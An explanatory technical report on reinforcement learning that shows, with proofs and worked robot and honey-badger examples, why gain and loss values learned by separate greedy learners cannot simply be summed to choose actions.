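# Why separately learned gain and loss values cannot simply be summed for control

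## Action values and agents that learn gains and losses separately

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as an animal, a robot, or a game-playing program, can learn from reward and punishment which actions to take. Most of its algorithms treat reward as one number, positive for food and negative for an injury, for example, and the agent learns to predict the total. Some designs instead use one learner to predict future gains and another to predict future losses, and the agent acts on the difference between the two predictions. This method is exact for predicting the results of a fixed way of behaving, but it can go badly wrong when the agent uses it to choose actions.

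### States, rewards and returns

At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward r (a number, possibly negative) and moves to a next state. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. This setup is called a Markov decision process. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each available action.

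Rewards arrive one after another, so the agent needs a single number for a whole stream of them. The usual choice is the discounted return:

> r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. When γ is below 1, an endless stream of bounded rewards has a finite value. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

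A delivery robot is at a fork where two one-way corridors lead to a charging dock worth +10. The short corridor takes three moves, and the second crosses a cable cover that jolts the robot, for a reward of −2. The long corridor takes five moves without a jolt. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3 for the short corridor and 0.9⁴ × 10, about 6.56, for the long one, so the long corridor is slightly better. With γ = 0.8, the short corridor is better (4.8 versus about 4.1) because discounting over the two extra moves now reduces the return more than the jolt does.

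An action value, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. The choice of π matters throughout this report, because the same action can have different values under different later policies. If the later policy is the best possible one, the value is the optimal action value, Q\*. An agent that knows Q\* does not need to plan ahead, because it can choose the available action with the largest value.

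### Learning a value from the next value

The return from any step equals that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step. In the short corridor, the last move is worth 10, the move before it is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, and the first move is worth 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. So an agent can correct its estimate for an action as soon as it has seen the reward and the next state, using its estimate for that state in place of the rewards it has not yet received.

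Suppose the robot starts with every estimate at zero and moves each one halfway towards its corrected figure. After one trip down the short corridor, the three estimates are 0, −1 and 5. The jolt has lowered the second and the dock has raised the third, but the estimate for the first move hasn't changed. After the second trip they are −0.45, 0.75 and 7.5. The jolt has now lowered the estimate for the first move, at the fork, and the dock begins to raise it on the third trip. The estimates then climb towards 6.3, 7 and 10.

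In a corridor there is only one way to go, so "the value of the next state" is unambiguous. Where the next state offers several actions, the learner has to use the value of one of them (or some average), and here the two classic algorithms part company. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the best one:

> Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan published in 1994 under a different name, uses the action that the agent actually takes next:

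> Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In both rules, s is the present state, a is the action taken there, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the state that the agent reached. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate (the robot above used 0.5). The bracket contains the error, which is the corrected figure minus the current estimate. In Q-learning, max_b takes the largest value among all actions b available in s′. In Sarsa, a′ is the action that the agent actually takes in s′, whether or not it is a good one. Sarsa is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.

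Q-learning and Sarsa can update an estimate differently after the same event. Suppose the fork has a third exit, an open stairwell that ends the trip with a reward of −20. The robot comes to the fork from a hallway, where its estimate for "go to the fork" is 5.9, and then goes down the stairs because it sometimes tries actions at random to learn about them. Q-learning leaves the hallway estimate at 5.9, because its target uses the best exit, which is still worth 6.56, and 0.9 × 6.56 is 5.9. Sarsa's target uses the exit the robot took, 0.9 × (−20) = −18, so with α = 0.1 the estimate drops to about 3.5.

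A standard demonstration puts an agent on a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each move and −100 for a fall, and has it act at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off. Sarsa learns a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during learning. The paths differ because Q-learning estimates the value of an action followed by optimal play, while Sarsa estimates the value of an action followed by the agent's own play, including its random moves.

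For a single learner, this difference matters mostly during exploration. Once the agent stops exploring, it takes the action its estimates rank highest, so the two rules use the same value. With a table of values, suitably shrinking step sizes and infinitely many visits to every state and action, Q-learning converges to Q\*, and so does Sarsa if exploration falls to zero in a suitable way. All of this depends on the learner's own estimates determining what the agent does, which they don't in an agent with two learners.

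### One reward, two learners and an arbitrator

Each reward can be written as a gain minus a loss, r = g − ℓ, where neither part is negative. A reward of +10 becomes g = 10 and ℓ = 0, and a reward of −2 becomes g = 0 and ℓ = 2. Wang and Uchibe (2026) make the same split in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, using max(r, 0) and min(r, 0), but they keep the punishment negative, so the reward is the sum of the two parts.

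The same reward can be split into gains and losses in more than one way. A move that gains 5 and loses 2 can be recorded as a gain of 3 and no loss, or as a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, and both satisfy r = g − ℓ. *A Story of Two Streams* (2019), which adapts Q-learning to model biases in how people process reward, uses the second kind of split. Its agent receives a positive and a negative reward at every step, either of which may be zero.

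The gain learner keeps a table Q_gain and updates it from g alone. The loss learner keeps Q_loss, the size of the expected future punishment, and updates it from ℓ alone. Something then has to choose. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave that part the name arbitrator. It receives each learner's value for every available action and picks the action with the highest sum, which here means the largest Q_gain(s, a) − Q_loss(s, a). (The term "sum" fits because losses count as negative.) In its plain form the arbitrator learns nothing itself. At the robot's fork, with γ = 0.9, it has these numbers to work with:

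| Exit | Gain value | Size of loss value | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short corridor | 8.10 | 1.80 | 6.30 |
| Long corridor | 6.56 | 0 | 6.56 |
| Stairwell | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The gain learner's values favour the short corridor and the loss learner's values favour the long one. The arbitrator picks the long one, as would a single learner trained on the undivided reward.

The learners pass on values and not just their preferred actions, which Russell and Zimdars claim as an advantage over designs whose parts only recommend actions. With only recommendations, the arbitrator at the fork would have one for each corridor and no way to weigh them. The values show that taking the long corridor reduces gains by 1.54 and losses by 1.80.

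### Why split the reward at all

A single learner handles the fork well, so there must be some other reason to learn gains and losses separately, and the oldest one comes from animals. Wang and Uchibe cite neuroscience that suggests distinct but interacting pathways for reward and punishment, and they place their own algorithm in a line of robot controllers that learn from the two signals separately. They argue that such designs suit navigation because collisions are essential learning signals there. They report that earlier designs of this kind learned faster at the start and explored more safely, but they object that in those designs goal-seeking and risk-avoiding behaviour develop largely independently and interact only when the agent mixes the two sets of values.

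Psychiatric modelling also uses separate gain and loss tables. *Split Q Learning* (2019) multiplies the two tables by separate weights and proposes settings for several disorders. For chronic pain, for example, the gain weights average 0.5 and the loss weights average 1. Unequal weights change what the agent pursues, so it models biased choice rather than maximising r.

Engineers have a more practical reason to learn values separately, which is that the parts can be easier to learn than the whole. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) recommends splitting the reward so that each part depends on only a few features of the state. The experiments in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), for example, use the game Pac-Boy, in which the player moves through a maze of 76 positions, earns 1 point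 for each fruit and loses 10 whenever either of two ghosts touches it. Fruit can lie in any of 75 places, so the game has about 10²⁸ states, but a learner responsible for a single fruit has only 152 combinations to consider, because it needs to know only where the player is and whether that fruit is still there.

Splitting the reward only into gains and losses shrinks the learning problem much less. The loss learner can ignore the fruit and track three positions, which have about 439,000 combinations, but the gain learner must still handle every possible layout of fruit. The loss learner can ignore the fruit only if it can predict future collisions without knowing where the fruit will draw the player next.

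The last reason to learn gains and losses separately is that it makes an agent's choices easier to explain. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. An observer can't tell from a single action value whether the swerve brought the car closer to the goal or kept it clear of an obstacle. They therefore compare two actions part by part. In a simulated moon landing, the parts include the penalty for crashing, the bonus for landing safely and the penalty for using fuel. For the robot, the long corridor is 1.54 worse than the short one on gains but 1.80 better on losses, so the robot took the detour to avoid the jolt. But if Q_loss describes losses that would follow from some behaviour other than the robot's own, this explanation is false even when the action is right.

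### The next action in each learner's update

That possibility comes from a gap in the description so far. The two learners update their tables like this:

> Q_gain(s, a) ← Q_gain(s, a) + α [ g + γ Q_gain(s′, a′) − Q_gain(s, a) ]
>
> Q_loss(s, a) ← Q_loss(s, a) + α [ ℓ + γ Q_loss(s′, a′) − Q_loss(s, a) ]

The action a′, whose value stands in for the future, is still unspecified. Juozapaitis and colleagues write several algorithms in a template of this form, and the algorithms differ only in the line that sets a′. Choosing a′ amounts to assuming a policy for the actions that follow the present one. Laroche and colleagues compare the options to ways of giving advice. An adviser might assume that they will control what happens next, assume that anything might happen next, or consider what the person asking will actually do.

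| Assumed future policy | Next action in the update | Other names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separately greedy learning | Each learner's own favourite: largest Q_gain for one, smallest Q_loss for the other | Local Q-learning, "egocentric" planning |
| Random-policy learning | The average over all actions, equally weighted | "Agnostic" planning |
| Shared-action learning | The arbitrator's action, the same for both learners | Local Sarsa, "empathic" planning |

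At the robot's fork, all three assumptions produce the figures in the earlier table, because both corridors are one-way and the stairwell ends the trip, so there is nothing left to decide after the first move. Now suppose the robot can also wait at the fork for a step. Waiting itself brings no gain or loss, so its entire value comes from the exit the robot takes afterwards, and the two learners' values favour different exits.

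An agent can choose the right action even when its summed values are wrong. Adding 100 to the sum for every exit would make every sum wrong without changing the robot's choice. Van Seijen and colleagues build their method on the observation that very different value functions can produce the same behaviour. Agents should therefore be compared by the return they earn. Given enough experience and a table large enough to hold its values, an agent with one learner, trained by Q-learning on the undivided reward, eventually earns the best achievable return. When does an arbitrator that acts on the sum of two separately learned values do as well?

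## Why gain and loss values add up when behaviour is fixed

The arbitrator's sum is exact whenever both learners predict the results of the same behaviour. Take any policy π, good or bad, and let Qπ_gain and Qπ_loss be its action values for the gains alone and for the sizes of the losses alone. Then, for every state and action:

> Qπ(s, a) = Qπ_gain(s, a) − Qπ_loss(s, a)

### The proof, line by line

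In the table below, E[…] is the probability-weighted average over everything that can happen after taking action a in state s and then following π. Each line equals the one above it.

| Line | Expression | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] | Definition of Qπ(s, a) |
| 2 | E[(g₀ − ℓ₀) + γ(g₁ − ℓ₁) + γ²(g₂ − ℓ₂) + …] | Every reward is a gain minus a loss |
| 3 | E[(g₀ + γg₁ + …) − (ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + …)] | Collecting the gains and the losses |
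| 4 | E[g₀ + γg₁ + …] − E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + …] | Linearity of expectation |
| 5 | Qπ_gain(s, a) − Qπ_loss(s, a) | Definitions of the two values |

Line 3 is valid because bounded rewards and a γ below 1 give both streams finite totals. Line 4 uses linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. The rule holds even when the two quantities are related, so it still applies if the routes with the largest gains also bring the largest losses. Line 5 is true only because both averages in line 4 are over the futures that π produces.

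The two tables also add up while the learners are still learning, provided that both start at zero, use the same step size α and put the same next action a′ into their updates. Write D for Q_gain − Q_loss. Subtracting the loss learner's update from the gain learner's gives

> D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + α [ r + γ D(s′, a′) − D(s, a) ]

which is Sarsa's rule applied to the undivided reward. In the short corridor, after the robot's second trip, the gain estimates for the three moves are 0, 2.25 and 7.5, and the loss estimates are 0.45, 1.5 and 0. The differences are −0.45, 0.75 and 7.5, exactly what the single learner had.

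### A two-step example with a chance event

Suppose the robot drives over a sill into a lobby and is jolted, for a loss of 1. The lobby is empty three times in four, and one more move then brings the robot to the dock, for a gain of 10. Otherwise the lobby is crowded. If the robot drives on, people knock into it, for a loss of 8, and it gets only a partial charge, for a gain of 4. The policy is to drive on in either case, and γ is 0.9.

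| Lobby | Probability | Discounted gains | Discounted losses | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 0.75 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Crowded | 0.25 | 3.6 | 8.2 | −4.6 |
| Average | | 7.65 | 2.8 | 4.85 |

Averaging the returns gives 4.85, and so does subtracting the average losses from the average gains. The two results match exactly even though gains are low here exactly when losses are high.

If the policy changes so that the robot turns back from a crowded lobby and ends the trip with no further gain or loss, the gain value becomes 6.75 and the loss value becomes 1. Their difference, 5.75, is again the correct return. But combining the gain value for driving on with the loss value for turning back gives 7.65 − 1 = 6.65, which is higher than the return of any policy.

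### What the proof depends on

For the two values to add up, both learners must evaluate the same policy with the same discount factor. The policy can be any policy, including the optimal one, so the optimal values Q\* split exactly into the gains and losses that follow from optimal play. In control, however, a learner that receives only gains or only losses cannot work out by itself what optimal play is.

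The reward must also be additive, equal to the gain minus the loss at every step. Any split into gains and losses meets this condition, but the condition restricts agents whose reward combines several quantities in another way, such as by multiplying progress by safety. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) allows any linear function of the parts, because a linear function can be moved outside the average.

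Finally, the agent's goal must be the expected total. Constant weights still satisfy this condition. If losses count double, the value of a policy is Qπ_gain − 2Qπ_loss, and the same proof works with 2ℓ in place of ℓ, but the agent then maximises a different quantity. At the fork with γ = 0.8, the short corridor has a gain value of 6.4 and a loss value of 1.6, so it beats the long one by 4.8 to 4.1. Doubling the losses lowers the short corridor's total to 3.2, and the robot takes the long corridor. The weighted values are added correctly, but the robot earns 4.1 in the original reward instead of 4.8.

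The weights have to stay constant over time. *LOD* (2025), a paper on discovering the hidden objectives of several learning agents, states this condition in its version of the proof. If losses counted double only after the first jolt, a learned loss total could not be corrected afterwards, because it doesn't show which losses came after that jolt. The designer would have to put the rule into the reward before learning started and include in the state whether a jolt had already happened.

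### Goals that break the sum

Gain and loss values no longer add up if the agent applies a nonlinear function to the totals, even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent values a trip by the square root of its total. A trip with gains of 25 and losses of 9 has a total of 16 and is worth 4, but taking the square roots separately gives 5 − 3 = 2.

Subtracting first and taking the square root afterwards works for that trip but fails in other cases. With no losses, a certain gain of 16 and an even chance of 0 or 32 both have a gain value of 16 and a loss value of 0, so no formula applied to the two values can distinguish them. Yet the certain gain is worth 4 to this agent and the gamble only about 2.8. The learned values are averages, but a curved goal also depends on the spread of outcomes.

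An agent that wants its worst 5% of outcomes to be as good as possible has a harder problem, because even the full distributions of gains and losses are not enough. Suppose a route brings a gain of 10 on 95% of trips and a loss of 20 on 5% of trips, with no other gains or losses. The average return is 8.5 whether or not the losses occur on trips with a gain. If the losses occur on the trips without a gain, the worst 5% of trips return −20. If they occur on trips with a gain, the worst 5% return −10. If gains and losses are independent, the worst 5% return −10.5 on average.

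In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built an agent that learns the whole distribution of each part's return. They note that the parts are usually dependent, so the distribution of the total in theory requires their joint distribution. They nevertheless treated the parts as independent, which worked much better in their experiments than modelling the dependence, and they believe this is because it gave them more samples to learn from. Their agent beat Rainbow, a strong game-playing algorithm, on the six Atari games they tried. But it picks actions by average return, and the average of a sum is the same whether or not its parts are independent. Their result is therefore not evidence that assuming independence would be harmless for an agent that chooses actions by their worst outcomes.

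### Why one-step choices cannot reveal the problem

When an action ends the episode, as at the robot's fork, the learners' assumptions about the future make no difference. The action's gain value is its average immediate gain, and its loss value is its average immediate loss. The difference between them is the average reward, which is also the action's optimal value.

The same is true of bandit tasks, in which a person, animal or program repeatedly chooses among the same options (like a row of slot machines) and each payout depends only on the latest choice. Suppose each learner does look ahead, and adds to its values the future value calculated as if its own highest-valued option will be chosen from the next round on. That future value is the same whichever option the agent takes now. If the learners' highest-valued options differ, the sum is too high by the same amount for every option,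 so the ranking is still correct.

An agent with separately greedy learners can choose perfectly in a bandit task and still fail in other tasks. A task can expose this fault only if it has at least two decisions in a row, the first decision affects what the agent can gain or lose at the second, and the learners would prefer different actions at the second.

### Component values as a diagnostic tool

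Because the sum is exact for a fixed policy, a designer can split a trained agent's value into the contributions of its reward components. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) built a set of tools on this property in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of any number of components, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of the component values. Their proof follows the lines above and pulls each weight out of the average as a constant. A designer can therefore change the weights without changing what has to be predicted for each component under a given policy.

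MacGlashan and colleagues applied the idea to soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and others estimate how good they are. Their version, SAC-D, has one value output per reward component and trains the policy to increase the weighted sum. Soft actor-critic keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. The plain version of SAC-D did clearly worse than the original algorithm across eight simulated control tasks, partly because it made the easy mistake of taking the lower estimate for each component separately. Suppose one network estimates a gain of 8 and a loss of 3, and the other a gain of 6 and a loss of 1. Both totals are 5, but combining the lower gain with the larger loss gives 6 − 3 = 3, which is neither network's estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take all the components from whichever network has the lower total.

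They also added a method for balancing the components' conflicting training signals. The components were not equally easy to learn, even though the split is exact in theory. With both changes, the split agent slightly outperformed the original on average, but on one task it ran only 26 training steps per second, compared with 174 for the original.

The diagnosis mostly compares each component's predicted return with its actual return. In a simulated moon landing, the predictions for the landing bonus went wrong at the end of successful flights. The simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait, so they did not show how close the bonus was. After the researchers added a measure of how long the craft had been still, the typical prediction error over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05. In the same game, the predicted value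 of the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, which is impossible for a penalty. Forcing it to stay at or below zero made the predictions easier to read but did not improve the agent's play.

A component's value can be large yet hardly differ between actions, so its size can be misleading. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence, roughly how far the agent's preferred action would shift if that component were dropped from the sum. This helped with a two-legged walker that is rewarded for moving forward over obstacles and penalized for falling. Early in training, the penalty had most of the influence and the predicted reward for moving forward was near zero, which suggested that the agent had settled on standing still. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 during training increased early forward progress. The researchers present these cases as illustrations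 of a method, and their agent eventually learned good policies for both tasks without such changes.

Later work uses component values in similar ways. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects language models to a trained controller that pumps water to hold two tanks at set levels, so users can ask why the controller acted as it did. The system splits the controller's value by reward component and by time. In one example, the split showed that the controller corrected one tank first and both tanks later. The system calculates these values by simulating the controller's own policy, so all the parts describe the same behaviour.

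Ruggeri and colleagues split values by time and by event for a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi heads straight for its passenger, and the split shows a possible penalty about ten steps ahead if traffic delays it three times. With 9 units, it refuels first. They suggest using the split to tune the penalty for running out of fuel, but do not report doing so. Their predictions were accurate on average when checked against exact calculations. But the largest errors in the predicted probability of an event reached about 0.78 for actions the taxi would not choose, which are the ones a user asks about when questioning its choice.

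A designer can also change the weights after training to alter the agent's behaviour. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, trained an agent to play Coup, a bluffing card game in which players may claim cards they do not hold. The agent learned a separate value for successful lies, but that value had zero weight in its choices, so it learned to play only to win. They then varied the weight from −5 to 5. With negative weights, lying fell to nearly zero and the win rate barely changed. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often.

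The component values in that experiment still describe the policy from training. Re-weighting them gives the right value for changing the present move and then playing as before, but the agent also applies the new weights to every later move. In a fixed environment with exact values, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well under the new weights as the old policy would, though it may do worse than an agent trained on those weights. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) describes its component values as estimates for the observed play. It learns them from the actions that footballers actually took next, and uses new weights only to see how the ranking of single actions would change.

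## Why they stop adding up when each learner assumes its own best future

Gain and loss values add up when both describe the results of one policy, but separately greedy learners each estimate values for their own best policy. The gain learner's value is the largest discounted gain that any policy could collect, and the loss learner's value is the smallest discounted loss that any policy could incur. Sometimes a single policy achieves both. When none does, the agent cannot achieve the net value given by their difference.

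### A hive with two actions

A honey badger at a hive can enter, which brings a gain of 10 from honey and a loss of 8 from stings, or leave, which brings neither.

| | Gain | Loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest gain with smallest loss | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The badger's best action is to enter, which is worth 2. The bottom row's total of 10 combines the honey from one action with the lack of stings from the other, and no single action is worth that much.

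At the hive, the sums are correct, 2 for entering and 0 for leaving, because either action ends the episode. The error appears one step earlier. Suppose the move to the hive brings no reward of its own and γ is 0.9. The gain learner values the move at 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it assumes the badger will then enter. The loss learner values it at 0.9 × 0 = 0 because it assumes the badger will then leave. The sum is 9, but the true value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

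More experience does not shrink this error. The badger enters the hive on every visit and the bees sting it every time, but the loss value of walking there stays at 0. This is because the loss learner's update for the walk uses the smallest loss available at the hive, and the badger can always leave with a loss of 0.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with naming this fault the "illusion of control". Each learner values the present as if it will choose every later action, but the arbitrator will choose them. The fault also arises outside gains and losses. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) discusses a car that must avoid several pedestrians. The car can compute the value of avoiding each pedestrian separately and then add the values, but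 each value assumes the car will drive as if the other pedestrians were absent.

### The sum is never too low

Write G(s, a) for the gain learner's value, the largest gain value that any policy can achieve after action a in state s. Write L(s, a) for the loss learner's value, the smallest loss value that any policy can achieve. Then, in every state and for every action,

> G(s, a) − L(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a)

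To prove it, take a policy π\* that is optimal for the undivided reward. Its gain and loss values come from the same behaviour, so they add up exactly:

> Q\*(s, a) = Qπ\*_gain(s, a) − Qπ\*_loss(s, a)

G is the largest gain value over all policies, and π\* is one of those policies, so Qπ\*_gain cannot exceed G. Similarly, L is the smallest loss value over all policies, so Qπ\*_loss cannot be below L. Replacing Qπ\*_gain with G and Qπ\*_loss with L therefore cannot lower the right side, which gives the inequality.

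The proof also gives the size of the error. If e(s, a) is the overestimate, the sum minus Q\*, then

> e(s, a) = [G(s, a) − Qπ\*_gain(s, a)] + [Qπ\*_loss(s, a) − L(s, a)]

The first bracket is the gain that an agent gives up by acting optimally, and the second is the loss it accepts beyond the minimum. For the walk to the hive, the badger gives up no honey but accepts stings, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the stings were a loss of 12 instead, the badger should leave. The sum for the walk would still be 9 but the true value would be 0, so the error would be 9, all of it from honey the badger should give up.

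There is a way to see the inequality without algebra. Imagine an agent that can split into two copies, sending one after gains and the other away from harm, and that receives the first copy's gains and the second copy's losses. The sum is exactly what this agent could earn. It can never do worse than an ordinary agent, because it can always send both copies the same way. (Whether chance treats the two copies alike makes no difference, since only the averages matter.)

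Singh and Cohn (1997), in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, reasoned this way about an agent with several tasks at once, such as a mail robot that must find recipients, avoid obstacles and stay charged. If the robot could choose an action for each task independently, its best total would be the sum of the tasks' separate best values. Because the choice for one task restricts the choices for the others, that sum is only an upper bound on what the robot can achieve. Splitting one reward into gains and losses is the most restrictive case, because both "tasks" must always take the same action.

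Each policy at the hive can be plotted as a point, with its gain value on the horizontal axis and its loss value on the vertical axis. Entering is at (10, 8), leaving is at (0, 0), and a policy that enters with some probability lies on the straight line between them. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) uses a general version of this set, covering any features of the future that an agent might care about, and shows that it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The separately greedy sum uses the point (10, 0), which pairs the most honey with the fewest stings but is not on the line, so no policy achieves it.

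Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, prove the inequality for any number of reward components with positive weights, whatever the sign of the rewards. They note that it agrees with a bound that Nemecek and Parr published independently in 2021. The inequality holds for exact values, but partly trained tables can violate it. If both tables start at zero and the badger is several moves from the hive, the sum there stays at 0, below the true value, until updates have carried the honey's value back to that position.

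The direction of the error also depends on the loss learner assuming the least loss. In MaxPain, a family of robot controllers that Wang and Uchibe build on, the loss learner instead assumes that later actions will bring the largest possible loss. Subtracting that loss from G never gives a number above Q\*, because the policy that collects the most gain loses at most that much, and Q\* is at least that policy's true value. With stings of 12, the badger's walk gets 9 − 10.8 = −1.8, although the badger could walk there, leave and lose nothing. Wang and Uchibe's own controller mixes a goal-seeking policy with a pain-avoiding one instead of acting on this difference.

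### Where the extra value comes from

The error enters at one particular place in the learners' updates. Once learning has settled, their values satisfy

> G(s, a) = E[ g + γ max_b G(s′, b) ]
>
> L(s, a) = E[ ℓ + γ min_b L(s′, b) ]

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves max_b G(s′, b) − min_b L(s′, b) as the value of the next state. A single learner trained on the whole reward would use max_b [G(s′, b) − L(s′, b)], the largest difference for any one action. Laroche and colleagues describe the fault as inverting the maximum and the sum. Taking the maximum first lets each learner pick its own action b, so the result is at least as large as the single learner's value.

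Call the gap between these two quantities the disagreement d(s′). At the hive it is (10 − 0) − 2 = 8. The sum then obeys

> Sum(s, a) = E[ r + γ d(s′) + γ max_b Sum(s′, b) ]

This is the equation for optimal values in an altered task, where the agent receives its reward r plus a bonus of γ d(s′) whenever it arrives in a state where the learners' highest-valued actions conflict. An agent that acts on the sum therefore behaves optimally for this altered reward rather than for r. If it can stay in such a state, it can expect the bonus again at each step.

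The altered task also gives an upper bound on the error. By the inequality already proved, the best total for reward and bonus together is at most the best total for the reward alone plus the best total for the bonus alone. So e(s, a) is at most the value of a task whose only rewards are the bonuses. Adamczyk and colleagues derive this bound and add a cruder one, the largest single bonus divided by 1 − γ. For the badger the cruder bound is 7.2 / 0.1 = 72, ten times the actual error, because it allows for a bonus at every step and the badger can reach the hive only once. Computing the tighter bound means solving another control problem over the same states, which is about as much work as solving the original problem without splitting the reward.

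In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) derive an exact correction for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random. They combine two learned policies by taking a weighted average of their optimal values, and prove that the true optimal value equals this average minus a correction that depends on how differently the two policies distribute their choices in future states. The average is therefore nearly right when the policies nearly agree, but too optimistic when they choose different actions. Hunt and colleagues also report that acting on the uncorrected average can fail even when every component value is known exactly. The correction becomes much harder to learn with more than two components, but combining gains and losses requires only two.

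### When the sum is exact

The sum equals Q\*(s, a) if and only if one policy, followed after action a, gives both the largest gain value and the smallest loss value.

Suppose such a policy π exists. Its gains and losses add up, so its value is G(s, a) − L(s, a). No policy is worth more than Q\*(s, a), and Q\*(s, a) is never more than G(s, a) − L(s, a), so Q\*(s, a) must equal G(s, a) − L(s, a). Conversely, suppose the sum is exact, so that e(s, a) is zero. Neither bracket in the formula for e can be negative, so both are zero, and π\* itself gives the largest gain value and the smallest loss value.

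A common kind of task meets this condition. In a maze with one exit worth 10 and a loss of 1 for every move, the shortest route maximises the discounted gain and stops the losses soonest, so both learners assume the same route from every square. If the maze also has an exit with no prize, the learners can assume different routes. From a junction three moves from the prize and one move from the empty exit, the prize route has a gain value of 8.1 and a loss value of 2.71, totalling 5.39. The loss learner instead assumes the empty exit, with a loss value of 1. The learners therefore pass back a value based on 8.1 − 1 = 7.1 to the square before the junction, although the prize route's total is still 5.39.

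The two learners' values can be summed correctly if one policy is optimal for both, even if the learners rank actions differently. Ties make this easier. If a beekeeper has smoked the hive and the bees do not sting, entering and leaving have the same loss value, so the gain learner's best action is optimal for both learners and the summed value of 10 at the hive is correct.

The learners have to agree at every later state that the shared policy can reach, not just at the next decision. Suppose the badger is two moves from the hive on a path with no turnings. Both learners assume the same next move, because there is only one, but their values still sum to 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, while the true value is 1.62.

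### When an inexact sum still picks the right action

Let a\* be the best action in state s. The arbitrator picks it, even from inexact values, if its sum is larger than the sum for every other action a, that is, if

> Q\*(s, a\*) + e(s, a\*) > Q\*(s, a) + e(s, a)

Moving the terms around gives the condition

> e(s, a) − e(s, a\*) < Q\*(s, a\*) − Q\*(s, a)

The right side is a\*'s true advantage over a. The agent still picks the best action, a\*, as long as no other action's value is inflated by more than a\*'s own inflation plus a\*'s advantage over that action.

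Suppose the badger can either walk to the hive or end the episode by eating from a nearby berry bush. No decisions follow eating from the bush, so the sum of its gain and loss values is exact.

| Choice | True value | Sum | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the hive | 1.8 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Bush with berries worth 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bush with berries worth 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The hive's value is inflated by 7.2. If the berries are worth 1.5, the hive is the better choice anyway, so the error doesn't change what the badger does. If the berries are worth 3, the bush is better by 1.2, but the badger still walks past it to the hive, and would do so even if the berries were worth 8.

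Choosing wrongly leaves the badger 1.2 worse off here, much less than the overestimate of 7.2. In general, an agent chooses a worse action only if the action's overestimate makes up for its true disadvantage, so the shortfall from a single wrong choice never exceeds that overestimate. Adamczyk and colleagues bound the shortfall from a sequence of such choices by the discounted sum of their caps on e along the agent's path. That sum can become large when the path passes through many states where the learners disagree.

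Some situations pass the test without any calculation, such as when only gains, or only losses, still depend on what the agent does. If the badger loses 1 to the weather at every step whatever it does, the loss value is the same for every policy, so every policy is optimal for the loss learner and the sum is exact. The sum is still exact if the present action brings its own loss, as long as the agent's later actions don't affect later losses.

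The sums also rank actions correctly, as in a bandit task, when every available action leads to the same later decisions after the same delay. Suppose two equally long paths lead to the hive, and one has a berry worth 1 along the way. The sums are 10 and 9, and the true values are 2.8 and 1.8. Both sums are too high by 7.2, so the badger still takes the path with the berry.

Adding the learned values can rank actions wrongly even when the present action does not affect later losses. Suppose a badger must choose between two hives, and at either one it loses 8 to stings if it enters and nothing if it stays out. The first hive holds honey worth 10. The second is empty, but has berries worth 5 outside, which the badger can eat without entering. The first hive is really worth 2 and the second 5, but the learned values add up to 10 and 5. The first total is too high because the gain learner counts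 the honey, which the badger can get only by entering, while the loss learner counts no stings, which is correct only if the badger stays out.

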